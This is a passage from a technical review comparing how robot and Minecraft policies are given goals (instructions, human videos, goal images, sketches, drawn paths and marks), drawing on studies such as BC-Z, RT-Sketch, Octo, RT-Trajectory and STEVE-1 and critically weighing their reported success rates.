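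Those results have held up only in part. Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, tested TRA on eight simulated datasets, mostly mazes in which a policy has to join short recorded routes into longer ones. The goals were states or images, with no instructions. TRA averaged 27 per cent success and plain goal-conditioned cloning 26. TRA raised a simulated humanoid's success in a medium-sized maze from 29 to 45 per cent. But it lowered the success of a simulated four-legged robot navigating from camera images, from 67 to 52 per cent in the medium maze and from 24 to 17 in the large one. The paper's own method, which predicts the embedding of a later state and needs no mismatched examples, averaged 35 per cent and did about as well as plain cloning in those two camera-based mazes.

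## Instructions and human videos on unseen tasks: BC-Z

LangLfP and GRIF need few language labels because they train mostly on goal images. In *BC-Z*, Jang, Irpan and colleagues (2022) instead gave operators a task before each recording, so every demonstration came with a sentence describing the task. They wanted to know whether a robot that had learned 100 tasks this way could do others that nobody had demonstrated on it. They also tried specifying the task with a video of a person doing it.

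To make a video, a person does the task once, in any room, without setting up the finished scene beforehand as for a goal image. Jang and colleagues found that people could record themselves five to seven times faster than they could operate the robot. But a hand is not a gripper, and the video may show a different room from a different angle. (In Minecraft, a goal clip can show the same character that the agent controls, which avoids the problem.)

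### One policy for 100 tasks

Over five months, seven operators used virtual-reality controllers to record about 125 hours of demonstrations, 25,877 in total, on 12 robots. The 100 tasks included wiping, pushing, stacking and placing one object in another. Twenty-one of the tasks used one set of objects, and the other 79 used a separate set. People also recorded 18,726 videos of themselves doing the same tasks in homes and offices.

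In just over half of the demonstrations, the current policy controlled the robot and the operator took over when it was about to fail. These recordings show how to recover from the policy's mistakes. In a test with equal numbers of episodes, making half of the data recordings of this kind raised success on eight tasks from 23 to 47 per cent.

As in LangLfP, the policy receives the command as a task embedding z, here of 512 numbers. A frozen, pretrained language model encodes sentences, and an image network encodes videos, taking 20 frames arranged in a grid as a single image. The task embedding scales and shifts the features that the policy's own image network extracts from the robot's camera. The policy chooses an action ten times a second. Jang and colleagues trained separate policies for sentences and videos, with the same architecture.

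### Why the video encoder learned from sentences

When the video encoder learned only from how well the policy imitated the demonstrations, it overfitted to the objects in the opening scene. With an added contrastive loss between videos, the embeddings still collapsed into two clusters, one for each set of objects, probably because recognising the objects was the easiest way to tell videos apart. Recognising the objects isn't enough to identify the task, because "place towel in tray" and "wipe tray with towel" involve the same objects but need different movements.

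Jang and colleagues therefore also trained the encoder to predict the embedding of the matching sentence. The loss is

L = L_BC + (1 − z_h·z_ℓ) + (1 − z_e·z_ℓ)

where L_BC is the behavioural cloning loss, z_h is the embedding of a human video, z_e that of a robot recording of the same task, and z_ℓ that of the sentence. All three vectors have length 1, so each bracket is zero when the video's vector equals the sentence's. The sentence encoder is frozen, so only the video embeddings move. In a version trained without L_BC, 84 per cent of new videos of training tasks landed closest to the correct sentence out of 100.

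The drawback is that this rewards the video encoder for discarding whatever the sentence omits, such as the path or speed of the hand. A video in BC-Z is therefore largely an indirect way of giving an instruction, since an encoder that matched the sentences perfectly would give the policy exactly the same input for a video as for its sentence.

### Success with each kind of command

The table shows average success rates. The robot received new videos even for the training tasks. For each held-out task, Jang and colleagues averaged the embeddings of ten videos. The held-out tests in the table had four or five irrelevant objects in the scene.

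| Tasks | Task number | Instruction | Human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 training tasks | 42% | 40% | 24% |
| 28 held-out tasks | – | 32% | 4% |
| 4 held-out tasks within one object set | – | 48% | 19% |
| 24 held-out tasks that mix the two sets | – | 29% | 2% |

The often-quoted 44 per cent success rate averages only the 24 held-out tasks on which the robot succeeded at least once. The average across all 28 tasks was 38 per cent. Both figures come from an easier version of the test, with one irrelevant object.

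The held-out tasks recombine familiar parts. The robot had practised placing grapes in some containers and other objects in the ceramic bowl, but never grapes in the ceramic bowl. Sentences suit such new combinations because "grapes" and "ceramic bowl" both appear in training sentences. Videos nearly stopped working on tasks that mixed the two object sets, which suggests that the sentence loss had only partly corrected the encoder's tendency to sort by objects.

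### Understanding or control

Even when given a task number, which identifies a training task unambiguously, the robot failed 58 per cent of the time. Replacing the number with a sentence lowered success by only two percentage points. Jang and colleagues conclude that control limits the language policy more than understanding the instruction does. Success was much lower with videos, even on training tasks, so they consider inferring the task from a video to be hard in itself.

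The robot's mistakes support the point about control. With a new instruction, it usually moved towards the right objects and then failed in the last centimetre, because it didn't close the gripper, didn't let go or narrowly missed the target. The recordings with corrections also support it, since they roughly doubled success without any change to the commands.

The similar averages for numbers and sentences are weaker evidence. They cover only sentences from training, whereas the conclusion is about new sentences, which have no task number. Results with numbers and sentences also differed widely on individual tasks. On "move the arm in a circular motion", the robot succeeded 69 per cent of the time with a task number and 12 per cent with the sentence. On "place the pepper on the white sponge", the figures were 36 and 83 per cent. With videos, the robot scored zero on both tasks that involved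 moving in a circle, even though a video shows the circle. This would be expected if the encoder had learned to discard motion.

### Should one policy do many tasks?

BC-Z also provides evidence that training on many tasks can improve performance on an individual task. The policy trained on all tasks succeeded at "place the bottle in the ceramic bowl" 52 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for a policy trained only on that task's 1,000 demonstrations.

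The comparison covers only one task, and the general policy had about 26 times as much data, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of varied tasks from that of more recordings. The single-task policy also had to handle different robots, backgrounds and bowls. In simulation, 37 demonstrations were enough for 97 per cent success when every object had a fixed position, but 40 demonstrations gave 56 per cent when positions were random. The single-task policy seems to have done poorly because 1,000 demonstrations were too few for so much variation, not because specialised policies are inherently poor.

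More persuasively, Jang and colleagues compared the general policy with specialists on the four held-out tasks that stayed within one object set. The specialists trained on more than 300 demonstrations, including corrections, and never succeeded. The general policy averaged 48 per cent success with no demonstrations of those tasks.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the TRI LBM Team (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute compared general and single-task policies more carefully. They trained general policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including more than 500 tasks of their own. The people running the real robots didn't know which policy they were testing. Without further training, the general policy matched single-task policies in simulation but did worse on real robots under normal conditions. An error in how the team scaled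 its training data may have contributed. After fine-tuning on the task at hand, the general policy beat the single-task policies overall. At setting a breakfast table, a general policy fine-tuned on 15 per cent of the demonstrations outperformed a single-task policy trained on all of them.

So the general policy in this study was mainly a better starting point for a specialist policy. The single-task policies also performed far better than BC-Z's, which left less room for improvement.

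Fine-tuning can also make a policy worse at tasks it had already learned. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HOST*, fine-tuned three general robot policies on new tasks, with 50 demonstrations each. On seven familiar tasks, the policies kept only 20, 22 and 43 per cent of their earlier success. A policy that could learn a new task from a prompt would avoid this loss, because its parameters would not change.

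### Human videos since BC-Z

In BC-Z, the success rate on held-out tasks was 28 percentage points higher with instructions than with human videos. That gap has since closed, and videos do better in most recent comparisons. But success on unseen tasks varies widely between tests, and the newer systems needed special training to use the videos.

HOST has the highest success rate, at 62 per cent. It controlled a real two-armed robot on tasks that required skills absent from its training. It received one human video of each task, and its parameters did not change. The best policies that received only an instruction reached 17 per cent. One of these was π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a pretrained vision-language model further trained to output robot actions. HOST also received an instruction, so the comparison is between an instruction with a video and an instruction alone.

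Older methods of using a video reached at most 19 per cent in the same test. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to timing. A person and a robot work at different speeds, so the part of the video that matters now may be well ahead of or behind the robot's clock. They changed how the policy used the video in steps:

| How the policy used the video | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Whole video as input | 21% |
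| Segment chosen by elapsed time | 29% |
| Segment chosen by progress through the task | 45% |
| Also trained to predict what the robot should do to match the video's next part | 62% |

HOST first estimates how far the robot has got, then predicts what the robot's own cameras should see next and works out the actions. Chen and colleagues tested it on only one type of robot. Also, a video doesn't show how hard to press or grip.

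Training can also teach a policy to ignore the human video, because on familiar tasks the robot's recent movements and the instruction are often enough to predict what comes next. *Zero-WAM* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) countered this by also training the model to predict several later stretches of the robot's video, which are harder to guess without the human video. This raised success on seven unseen tasks in simulation from 29 to 47 per cent. A version trained and commanded with text alone scored 39 per cent, so human videos worked better than text only with the added training.

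Zhou and colleagues used AI models to generate the human videos for that simulation from robot recordings of the same tasks, which may have made them easier to follow than videos of real people. On a real robot, Zero-WAM succeeded more often than a different model commanded with text in all three groups of tasks, by 53 to 43 per cent, 33 to 10 and 17 to 0, with 30 attempts per group.

Results are much lower on *The Imitator Game*, a benchmark by Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026) that uses real human videos. Policies that take only text received detailed, human-checked captions of the videos. On familiar tasks in simulation, the best video-prompted policy succeeded 81 per cent of the time and the best caption-prompted one, π0.5, 73 per cent. On five unseen tasks, no policy averaged more than 13 per cent. With ten robot demonstrations of each unseen task, π0.5 reached 85 per cent, so the tasks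 were feasible.

In *RoboDemo*, Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2026) later ran newer systems on the same five tasks. Zero-WAM reached 22 per cent, less than half its score in its own test, and π0.5 reached 10 per cent. Their own system, RoboDemo, averaged 11.5 per cent, nearly all of it from folding a box. The unseen tasks in *The Imitator Game* have new objects and layouts, whereas BC-Z's held-out tasks used familiar objects, so these figures don't show that robots have got worse since BC-Z.

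A fairer test compares the two kinds of command using the same model. In *Monkey See, Can Monkey Do?*, Gu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) adapted π0.5 to take human videos directly and compared it with a version given a sentence that a vision-language model wrote from the same video. On ten cluttered simulated tasks, the published scores average about 44 per cent with the video and 16 per cent with the sentence. Both versions had trained on these tasks, so the experiment doesn't measure generalisation to new ones. Errors in the written sentences also lower the language score, and a person might have phrased the instructions better. Even with videos, success rates on multi-stage tasks stayed below about 25 per cent.

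A video can also overspecify a task, because it shows one way of doing it with particular objects. *The Imitator Game* measures this by changing the robot's scene. Four policies, fine-tuned on a few robot demonstrations, averaged 42 per cent success on a real robot when the scene matched the video. They did almost as well with a different object of the same kind. When the robot had to achieve the same result with something that works differently, such as matcha powder instead of a tea bag, success fell to 29 per cent. The best video-prompted policy fell the most, from 56 per cent with a similar object to 29. With captions, π0.5 still fell from 37 to 28 per cent, since the captions described the video's objects and movements in detail. A shorter instruction, such as "make tea", would at least have left the choice of ingredients open.

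## Instructions, goal images and sketches on one robot: RT-Sketch

Ideally, a comparison of goal specifications would keep the robot, the recordings and the network the same and change only the form of the goal. Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *RT-Sketch*, came closest to this. They compared three policies trained on the same 80,000 or so recordings. One took sentences, one took goal images and one took hand-drawn sketches of the finished scene. (LangLfP had scored about the same with text as its predecessor did with images, but only on one simulated desk.)

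With a sketch, the user can show where the cup and the plate should go and leave out the spoon.

### Three policies from one dataset

The language policy was RT-1, an earlier Google system. It was trained on recordings of operators using virtual-reality controllers to steer a one-armed wheeled robot through office-kitchen tasks, such as moving a can near an apple or opening a drawer. RT-1 takes the last six camera images and a sentence as input. The sentence adjusts the features that the image network extracts, and a transformer then chooses the next movement or ends the episode.

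For the two visual policies, Sundaresan and colleagues removed the sentence input and stacked the goal picture with the six camera images, so the image network processes all seven together. They left the rest of the network unchanged. They trained RT-Goal-Image with the last frame of each recording as its goal, which is ordinary hindsight relabelling, and RT-Sketch with a sketch of that frame.

Drawing 80,000 sketches by hand was impractical, so the team drew 500 and used them to fine-tune a network that turns photographs into line drawings. They traced black outlines of the table, the drawers and the relevant objects over final frames from the recordings, leaving out the robot's arm. The network had already been trained on 1,000 internet pictures, each with five outlines by different people.

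The drawing network is a generative adversarial network, in which a generator T produces sketches and a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from human ones. The generator improves by making that harder. For a photograph o with K human sketches g_1, …, g_K, the loss is

L = (λ/K) Σ_k L_GAN(o, g_k) + min_k |T(o) − g_k|

The first term is the adversarial loss, weighted by λ. The second is the pixel difference between the generated sketch and the most similar human one. Suppose two of five people draw a dog's collar and three don't. Averaging the difference over all five would favour a faint, partial collar, whereas taking the minimum lets the network match one person's drawing. The choice matters only for the internet pictures, since each robot image had a single sketch.

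Other methods that optimise each drawing separately take minutes per image. Even at one minute each, 80,000 drawings would take one machine 56 days. The trained generator can process the whole dataset in bulk.

For each training example, RT-Sketch was given a randomly chosen type of goal: a line sketch, a coloured sketch, an edge-detected photograph or the original photograph. This was meant to prepare the policy for different drawing styles, but it weakens the comparison with RT-Goal-Image, which trained on less varied goals. Some of RT-Sketch's advantage may come from that variety rather than from the use of sketches. Testing RT-Sketch with photographs as goals in the hardest scenes would have helped to separate these effects, but the published tests don't include this.

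### How the team measured success

The main test covered six skills: moving one object near another, taking an object out of a drawer, opening a drawer, closing a drawer, knocking an object over and standing an object upright. Each skill had 15 scenarios. For each one, the team arranged the objects as they should end up, photographed them, sketched the photograph and wrote an instruction. An operator restored the starting arrangement before each policy's attempt.

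The first measure was the distance in camera pixels between where the moved object ended up and where the goal photograph showed it. For the second, 62 people with no knowledge of the system watched videos of the attempts, with 8 to 12 people for each skill. They rated from 1 to 7 how well the robot had done what the instruction described and how well the final arrangement matched the visual goal.

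Two further tests made the task harder. One repeated the 15 "move near" scenarios with five to nine irrelevant objects added and compared only the visual policies. The other used 15 scenarios with ambiguous or unusual instructions and compared only RT-1 and RT-Sketch.

The table gives the average position error and the share of attempts with excessive retrying, in which the robot keeps grasping and moving objects to match the goal more closely. The robot's movements aren't precise enough for this, so it may undo its own progress or knock objects off the table.

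| Test | Error: sentence | Error: sketch | Error: photograph | Retrying: sentence | Retrying: sketch | Retrying: photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move near | 5.43 | 3.49 | 3.89 | 0% | 6% | 33% |
| Take from drawer | 5.69 | 4.77 | 4.74 | 0% | 13% | 20% |
| Open drawer | 4.51 | 3.34 | 4.98 | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Close drawer | 2.69 | 3.02 | 3.71 | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Knock over | 7.39 | 5.36 | 5.63 | 0% | 13% | 40% |
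| Stand upright | 7.84 | 5.08 | 4.18 | 6% | 0% | 27% |
| Irrelevant objects | – | 4.78 | 7.95 | – | 13% | 67% |
| Ambiguous instructions | 8.03 | 4.45 | – | 40% | 13% | – |

Averaged over the six ordinary skills, the error is 5.6 pixels for sentences, 4.2 for sketches and 4.5 for photographs. The sketch and photograph policies differ by less than the margin reported for each on every skill except opening drawers.

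The larger error for sentences comes partly from how error is measured. "Move the can near the apple" allows many final positions, and RT-1's input didn't indicate which one the photograph showed. A can on the wrong side of the apple counts as an error even though it satisfies the instruction. RT-1 had the smallest error of the three at closing drawers, where the instruction allows only one final position.

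### Too much retrying with photographs

RT-Goal-Image retried excessively in about 20 of its 90 ordinary attempts, compared with five for RT-Sketch and one for RT-1. With irrelevant objects on the table, it did so in 10 of 15 attempts. It often picked up the wrong object, put it down and picked it up again. In one scenario it took a blue Pepsi can when the goal was to move a blue bag of crisps.

Sundaresan and colleagues attribute the excessive retrying to an overspecified goal, with the policy focusing too much on small details of the photograph. That fits the results on ordinary skills, where retrying was rare with sketches and rarer still with sentences. But RT-1 also retried excessively in 40 per cent of attempts with ambiguous instructions, so a policy can do this without a picture to match, and an unclear target may be enough to cause it.

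The test with irrelevant objects also put goal photographs at a disadvantage. The team reused existing scenarios and added the objects after setting up the scene, so the photographs apparently showed the table without them. A robot that followed such a photograph strictly would have to remove the added objects. The sketches presumably left out the same objects, so the omission alone can't explain why RT-Sketch did better. RT-Sketch may have learned from its training sketches, which leave out details at random, that it doesn't need to remove everything missing from the goal.

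The pixel errors probably understate the harm from retrying, because the person measuring them chose the frame that best matched the goal, not the last frame. A robot that put the can in the right place and then knocked it off the table could still have a small error.

### Instructions chosen to be difficult

On the ambiguous instructions, RT-1's average error was 8.03 pixels and RT-Sketch's was 4.45. Human ratings of the final arrangement differed more. RT-Sketch's average was 2.79 times RT-1's, so RT-1 averaged at most 2.5 out of 7.

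The published averages combine all 15 scenarios, which posed three different problems. Some instructions were ambiguous even to a person, such as "move apple near orange" on a table with several oranges. Others were clear to a person but used wording that RT-1 had not learned, such as "move left apple near orange". The rest required the robot to infer the task, as in "complete the rainbow".

Only the first kind shows a real limit of the instruction, and a user could often fix it by adding a word such as "left". Sundaresan and colleagues acknowledge this, but RT-1's training had not prepared it for such words. When asked to move a bag of crisps to the left, it tried to open a drawer, which shows a weakness of its training data more than of language.

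Newer policies handle such wording better. In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested the vision-language-action model π0.5 on 120 simulated tasks, rewording each instruction in several ways. The model succeeded 38.0 per cent of the time when the instruction named everything directly, and 35.2 per cent when the model had to infer the object or place from the scene, as with "the yellow fruit" for a banana. Success fell to 26.9 per cent when the instruction left that information out, and to 22.8 per cent when it only expressed a wish, such as wanting the objects sorted by colour.

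So a current model would probably handle "left apple" much better than RT-1 did, but it might still fail on "complete the rainbow". An instruction that doesn't identify the orange remains a problem for any policy that can't ask for clarification.

A picture can also be ambiguous, but the two extra tests of RT-Sketch targeted only a weakness of photographs and a weakness of sentences. No similar test used scenarios chosen to be difficult for sketches, such as scenes with two objects that have the same outline.

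### Cans in the right place, lying down

Sketches and goal images both had a weakness on one ordinary skill, standing a can or bottle upright. RT-Sketch and RT-Goal-Image usually moved the object to the right place but left it on its side. RT-1 stood it up, but often in the wrong place.

The ranking by position error is the opposite: RT-Goal-Image had the smallest error on this skill, at 4.18 pixels, and RT-1 the largest, at 7.84. This is because the measure compares only the centres of objects, so a can lying exactly where it should stand scores almost perfectly. The human raters noticed this failure and gave RT-Sketch low marks for following the instruction.

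The goal pictures did show an upright can, but being upright is only a small change in the shape of one object, while the word "upright" is the main thing that distinguishes the task in many instructions. A policy trained to imitate actions could come to rely mostly on position, which matters in many more of its recordings. But this can't be the full explanation, since both visual policies succeeded at knocking cans over, which also depends on orientation. The published results don't explain why setting cans upright was so much harder.

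### Tracing and drawing freehand

The main results depend on an easy form of sketching. One person made all the test sketches in the main comparison by tracing over a photograph on a tablet. The team also tried freehand sketches, which the same person drew on a blank canvas next to the reference photograph. With these, the average error on the "move near" task rose from 3.49 to 7.21 pixels. That is worse than the 5.43 pixels RT-1 averaged when instructed with a plain sentence, although the freehand figure comes from only five attempts.

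| Goal given to RT-Sketch | Error, move near | Error, open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Freehand sketch | 7.21 | 3.75 |
| Traced sketch | 3.49 | 3.34 |
| Traced sketch with colour | 3.45 | 2.48 |
| Edge-detected photograph | 3.36 | 2.13 |

Freehand sketches often had the wrong perspective or scale, and the robot sometimes opened the wrong drawer. Raters gave the freehand sketches about 4 out of 7, compared with nearly 7 for traced ones.

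Someone who can trace the goal photograph already has a goal image. Sundaresan and colleagues point out that users can usually see the robot's current view and draw over that instead. They could trace the table and everything that should stay in place, but would have to draw the moved object in its new position by eye. Combining tracing with freehand drawing in this way is probably the most realistic use of RT-Sketch, and its accuracy would presumably fall between the traced and freehand results.

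Having only one sketcher seems to be less of a problem. Six other people made 30 sketches by tracing five of the "move near" goals, and 22 raters saw no significant drop in performance. But since everyone traced the same photographs, their sketches may differ much less than freehand ones would.

Sketching a goal therefore has no proven advantage over writing a clear sentence for a user who has only the current camera view and a pen. The evidence is stronger that a policy trained on machine-made sketches can follow human ones.

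### One set of weights: Octo

RT-1, RT-Goal-Image and RT-Sketch were separate policies, so each could have turned out better or worse for reasons unrelated to the type of goal. *Octo* (Ghosh, Walke and colleagues, 2024) avoided this with a single policy that accepts both instructions and goal images. The researchers trained it on 800,000 recordings from 25 datasets, covering several types of robot. They took each goal image from a random later moment in the same recording. If the recording also had an instruction, they randomly hid either the instruction or the goal image during training. Otherwise, they used only the goal image.

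The Octo paper reports a "25% higher success rate" with goal images than with instructions on tasks with WidowX, a small robot arm. This could mean an increase of 25 percentage points or a relative increase of 25 per cent. If instructions had worked half the time, the success rate with goal images would be 75 per cent in the first case and 62.5 per cent in the second.

The paper's wording elsewhere suggests percentage points. After fine-tuning, Octo scored 72 per cent and the next best method scored 20 per cent. The paper says that Octo beat it "by 52%", which is the difference in percentage points, whereas the relative increase is 260 per cent.

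The instruction tests on WidowX were putting a carrot on a plate and an aubergine in a pot. In a separate comparison, the smaller version of Octo succeeded at these two tasks 80 and 90 per cent of the time with instructions, an average of 85. Goal images could not have done 25 per cent better than that, because the success rate would be 110 per cent if the figure means percentage points and 106 if it means a relative increase. The reported advantage must therefore come from other trials, in which instructions did worse.

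In that separate comparison, the smaller Octo averaged 80 per cent with goal images, slightly less than with instructions. But the goal-image tasks were different and used objects that were not in the WidowX training data, so this comparison isn't fair either. With only 20 attempts for each kind of goal, one attempt changes the average by five points. Octo is therefore weaker evidence for goal images than the headline figure suggests.

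Ghosh, Walke and colleagues offer two explanations for the advantage. The first is that goal images give more information about how to do the task. A goal image shows exactly which object to move and where to put it, which could help a policy that has trouble connecting the word "carrot" to the carrot on the table. It doesn't show the movements needed to get the object there, though.

Their second explanation is that only 56 per cent of the training data has instructions. The imbalance during training was probably larger. If the software hid available instructions half the time, the policy trained with instructions on 28 per cent of examples and with goal images on the other 72 per cent. Goal images are also more varied because they come from random moments in a recording, while the instruction stays the same throughout. A larger language encoder didn't help, which the team thinks may be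 because most of the datasets lack rich and varied instructions.

The second explanation is more convincing, but the amount of data doesn't always determine which kind of goal works better. MDT also trained with far more goal images than instructions, yet it did better with instructions in its toy kitchen. Training Octo with equal numbers of both would show how much of the difference comes from the amount of data.

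### Drawing the path instead of the result

A sketch can also show how the robot should move. In *RT-Trajectory* (Gu, Kirmani and colleagues, 2023), the user draws the gripper's path over the robot's current view and marks where the gripper should close and open. The user doesn't need a picture of the finished scene, which avoids the problem with tracing.

The training sketches are also much easier to make than RT-Sketch's. They require no human sketches or drawing network, because the recordings already contain the gripper's position at every step. A program projects these positions into the camera image and joins them with a line. The amount of red in the line shows how far through the task the robot should be at each point, and green and blue circles mark where the gripper closes and opens. A second version, 2.5D, uses the amount of green in the line to show the gripper's height, which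 a flat drawing can't otherwise show.

Gu, Kirmani and colleagues trained these policies on about 73,000 of the RT-1 recordings, using a modified RT-1 network. They tested seven skills that were not in the training data, such as folding a towel, pushing a swivel chair and picking an object up from a chair.

| Goal | Success on seven new skills |
|---|---|
| Path with height | 67% |
| Flat path | 50% |
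| Goal image | 26% |
| Instruction, RT-1 | 17% |
| Instruction, RT-2 | 11% |

RT-2 is a larger language policy that also trained on images and text from the internet. Neither language policy folded the towel, while both versions with drawn paths did so 75 per cent of the time. The word "fold" was new to the language policies, but the shape of the path was more familiar, because folding a towel involves gripping one corner, carrying it across and letting go, much like moving a can. Height mattered most in the two chair tasks. Flat paths never worked in either, while paths with height worked 70 per cent of the time for pushing the swivel chair and 38 per cent for picking things up from a chair.

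The comparison favours drawn paths, however. For each scene's real test, the team used the first drawing that succeeded on a separate copy of the 2.5D policy, within a limited number of attempts. The 67 per cent is therefore closer to what an experienced user could achieve after some practice than to the result of a first attempt. They describe no similar search for better instructions. If none of the drawings worked, they used the last one, and the goal image was the final frame of that failed attempt, so RT-1's goal-image counterpart received a picture of the wrong result.

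The policy can correct a rough path by looking at the object. In another test, the team extracted paths from videos of people's hands, which gave wobbly lines. A conventional motion planner that followed these paths directly picked up objects 42 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for the policy with flat paths and 100 per cent with paths that included height. This flexibility is a disadvantage when the user draws a detour to avoid something fragile, because the policy may not follow it.

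Such drawings can also help train a policy. In *Sketch-to-Skill*, Yu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) convert drawn paths into three-dimensional movements, have the robot carry them out, and use the recordings to start its training. After further trial and error, the robot reached about 96 per cent of the performance of a baseline that used demonstrations by human operators.

### Pointing as an addition to words

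More recent systems often combine a drawing with an instruction. *CrayonRobo* (2025) uses marks on an image as goals because goal images contain redundant detail and words often fail to specify where or how to act. The user marks only what the instruction leaves unclear, rather than drawing the whole scene.

Lee, Duan and colleagues (2025) built *MolmoAct*, a vision-language-action model that predicts a short path for the gripper before it acts. A user can redraw the path if it leads to the wrong place. The team tested this with a clean bowl and a dirty one, starting with the ambiguous instruction "pick up the bowl" and then redirecting the robot to the other bowl. Redirecting it with a drawn path scored 75 per cent, 33 points more than with a new instruction. The team ran only 15 trials and scored them by progress through the task. The new instructions also had to differ from the ones used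 in training, which made them harder to follow, as in RT-Sketch's test of ambiguous language.

In *Guide, Think, Act*, Ling, Lian and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of mark in simulation. Their model, GTA-VLA, always receives an instruction, and the user can add a point, a box or a path. Even the version without marks received a detailed instruction.

| Input | Unfamiliar objects | Similar objects nearby |
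|---|---|---|
| Detailed instruction | 27.8% | 37.5% |
| Instruction and point | 40.9% | 54.2% |
| Instruction and box | 56.9% | 43.7% |

Boxes helped most with unfamiliar objects, where the difficulty was recognising the object. Points worked better than boxes among similar objects, because a box around one object may include part of its neighbour. When the objects differed only in colour, boxes did no better than words, at 41.6 per cent compared with 45.8 per cent for words.

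In a separate test on avoiding obstacles and following restricted routes, drawn paths raised success only from 27.8 to 30.5 per cent. RT-Trajectory had large gains, but the paths here were straight lines from the gripper to the target, which are a poor way to show a robot how to get around an obstacle. The simulator also supplied exact positions for the marks, which a person tapping on a screen would place less accurately.

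In *Action-Sketcher* (Tan, Co and colleagues, 2026), the robot's model does the drawing. It divides a request such as "clean the objects on the table" into steps and marks each one on the camera image with points, boxes and arrows. The user can correct the marks before the robot moves, and needs to draw only when the marks are wrong.

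## Text turned into visual goals in Minecraft: STEVE-1

Minecraft is a video game in which the player digs, gathers and builds in a large world made of blocks. It suits research on goals because people have uploaded far more gameplay video to the internet than exists for any robot. Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) built STEVE-1, an agent that sees only the screen, controls the mouse and keyboard, and follows short instructions such as "chop a tree".

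Like LangLfP and GRIF, STEVE-1 learns mostly from visual goals that need no labelling. But the policies in those systems trained on encoded sentences as well as encoded images, while STEVE-1's policy trains only on visual goals. Each one is a clip of 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds of play, encoded as a vector. When a user types an instruction, a second model called the prior translates it into a vector of the same kind. (Some robot systems generate a full picture of the goal instead.)

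### The policy and the prior

Lifshitz and colleagues write the whole agent as

p(τ|y) = p(z|y) p(τ|z)

Here y is the instruction, z is the embedding of a clip that shows the goal being reached, and τ is a trajectory of observations and actions. The prior, p(z|y), gives the probability of each clip embedding for an instruction. For "chop a tree", it should favour embeddings of clips in which a player is chopping a tree. The policy, p(τ|z), gives the probability of each trajectory for a given embedding. To follow an instruction, STEVE-1 draws one z from the prior and keeps it fixed while the policy chooses actions. (Strictly, the right-hand side is the probability of one particular z and τ together, and p(τ|y) would add this up over every z.)

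The instruction affects the actions only through z. If a user asks for exactly five logs, z probably won't encode the number, because no 0.8-second clip shows someone collecting five logs and then stopping.

The embeddings come from MineCLIP, an existing model that learned to match Minecraft videos with their transcripts. MineCLIP encodes text and clips as comparable vectors, but matching only requires a sentence to be closer to the right clip than to the wrong ones, so the two vectors can still differ a good deal. The prior helps because a policy trained on clip embeddings may respond badly to a text embedding. In tests without the prior, policies that received text embeddings directly performed worse, even though their training had included some.

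### Why 2,000 labels and $60 were enough

STEVE-1's ability to play comes mainly from VPT, a model that had learned to predict players' mouse and keyboard actions from 70,000 hours of online video. VPT could run, dig and chop, but its standard version did not take a goal as input. Lifshitz and colleagues added a transformed copy of z to VPT's image features and continued training the model by behavioural cloning on 54 million frames, about a month of play. Most of the frames came from paid players and the rest from VPT.

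The prior needed labels, so people described 2,000 clips, which together last less than half an hour. This was enough because the prior only has to learn how MineCLIP's text vectors relate to its clip vectors. The prior also had another 50,000 pairs that needed no further human labelling. GPT-3.5 wrote 8,000 more instructions, and MineCLIP found the five closest clips for each of the 10,000 texts.

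In one test, Lifshitz and colleagues removed every instruction containing "dirt" or "dig" from the prior's training data. STEVE-1 could still follow instructions to dig holes and get dirt, though it performed slightly worse on all tasks. The words were new only to the prior, since MineCLIP had learned from a large and varied set of online videos.

The $60 paid for 12 hours on a rented machine with eight graphics processors, at May 2023 prices. It excludes the cost of training VPT and MineCLIP. The extra training used about 1 per cent as much computing as training VPT had. When the team started from random weights instead of VPT's, the agent learned to collect dirt but could not find and chop down trees. In a field without equivalents of VPT and MineCLIP, the same method would cost far more.

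### Several goals in one training sequence

With ordinary hindsight relabelling, each training example has one goal. A user may change the goal in the middle of a game, however, so Lifshitz and colleagues pack several goals into each sequence:

1. Start at the beginning of a recorded segment and jump ahead by a random number of steps between 15 and 200.
2. Encode the 16-frame clip at that point and make it the goal for every step since the last jump.
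3. Jump ahead again from there, and repeat until the segment ends.

Suppose the first three jumps are 60, 130 and 90 steps. The policy trains on steps 1 to 60 with the clip at step 60 as its goal, on steps 61 to 190 with the clip at step 190, and on steps 191 to 280 with the clip at step 280. A segment has 640 steps, or 32 seconds of play, and the average jump is about 108 steps, so the policy trains with roughly six goals per segment.

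Each goal is at most 200 steps, or ten seconds, ahead. Longer limits made the agent perform worse, probably because a player's current action has little to do with what happens much later.

### Results on short tasks

The main test had 11 tasks that a player can finish within two and a half minutes, such as breaking leaves or going for a swim. Two longer tasks required completing goals in sequence. Lifshitz and colleagues report that STEVE-1 "robustly" completed 12 of the 13. This description is generous, because the 12 must include at least one of the longer tasks, and STEVE-1 succeeded at those only 50 and 70 per cent of the time.

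On four measures that a program could check, STEVE-1 did several times better with a suitable instruction than two versions of VPT:

| STEVE-1's result as a multiple of | Dirt | Wood | Seeds | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT with no goal | 75 | 4.9 | 22 | 4.3 |
| VPT with text instructions | 3.3 | 4.4 | 8.1 | 2.2 |

The 75-fold increase in dirt mainly shows that the instruction changed what the agent did, since VPT was given no goal and averaged well under one block. The comparison with text-conditioned VPT is more informative, and STEVE-1 did better with half as much time. But STEVE-1's averages come from only ten episodes per instruction.

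Users can also skip the prior and give the policy a clip directly, which worked better than text on some tasks. Lifshitz and colleagues suggest that the prior may not capture all of an instruction's meaning and that a clip is less ambiguous. The clips also had an advantage in the test because the team picked ones from the recordings that showed each task clearly.

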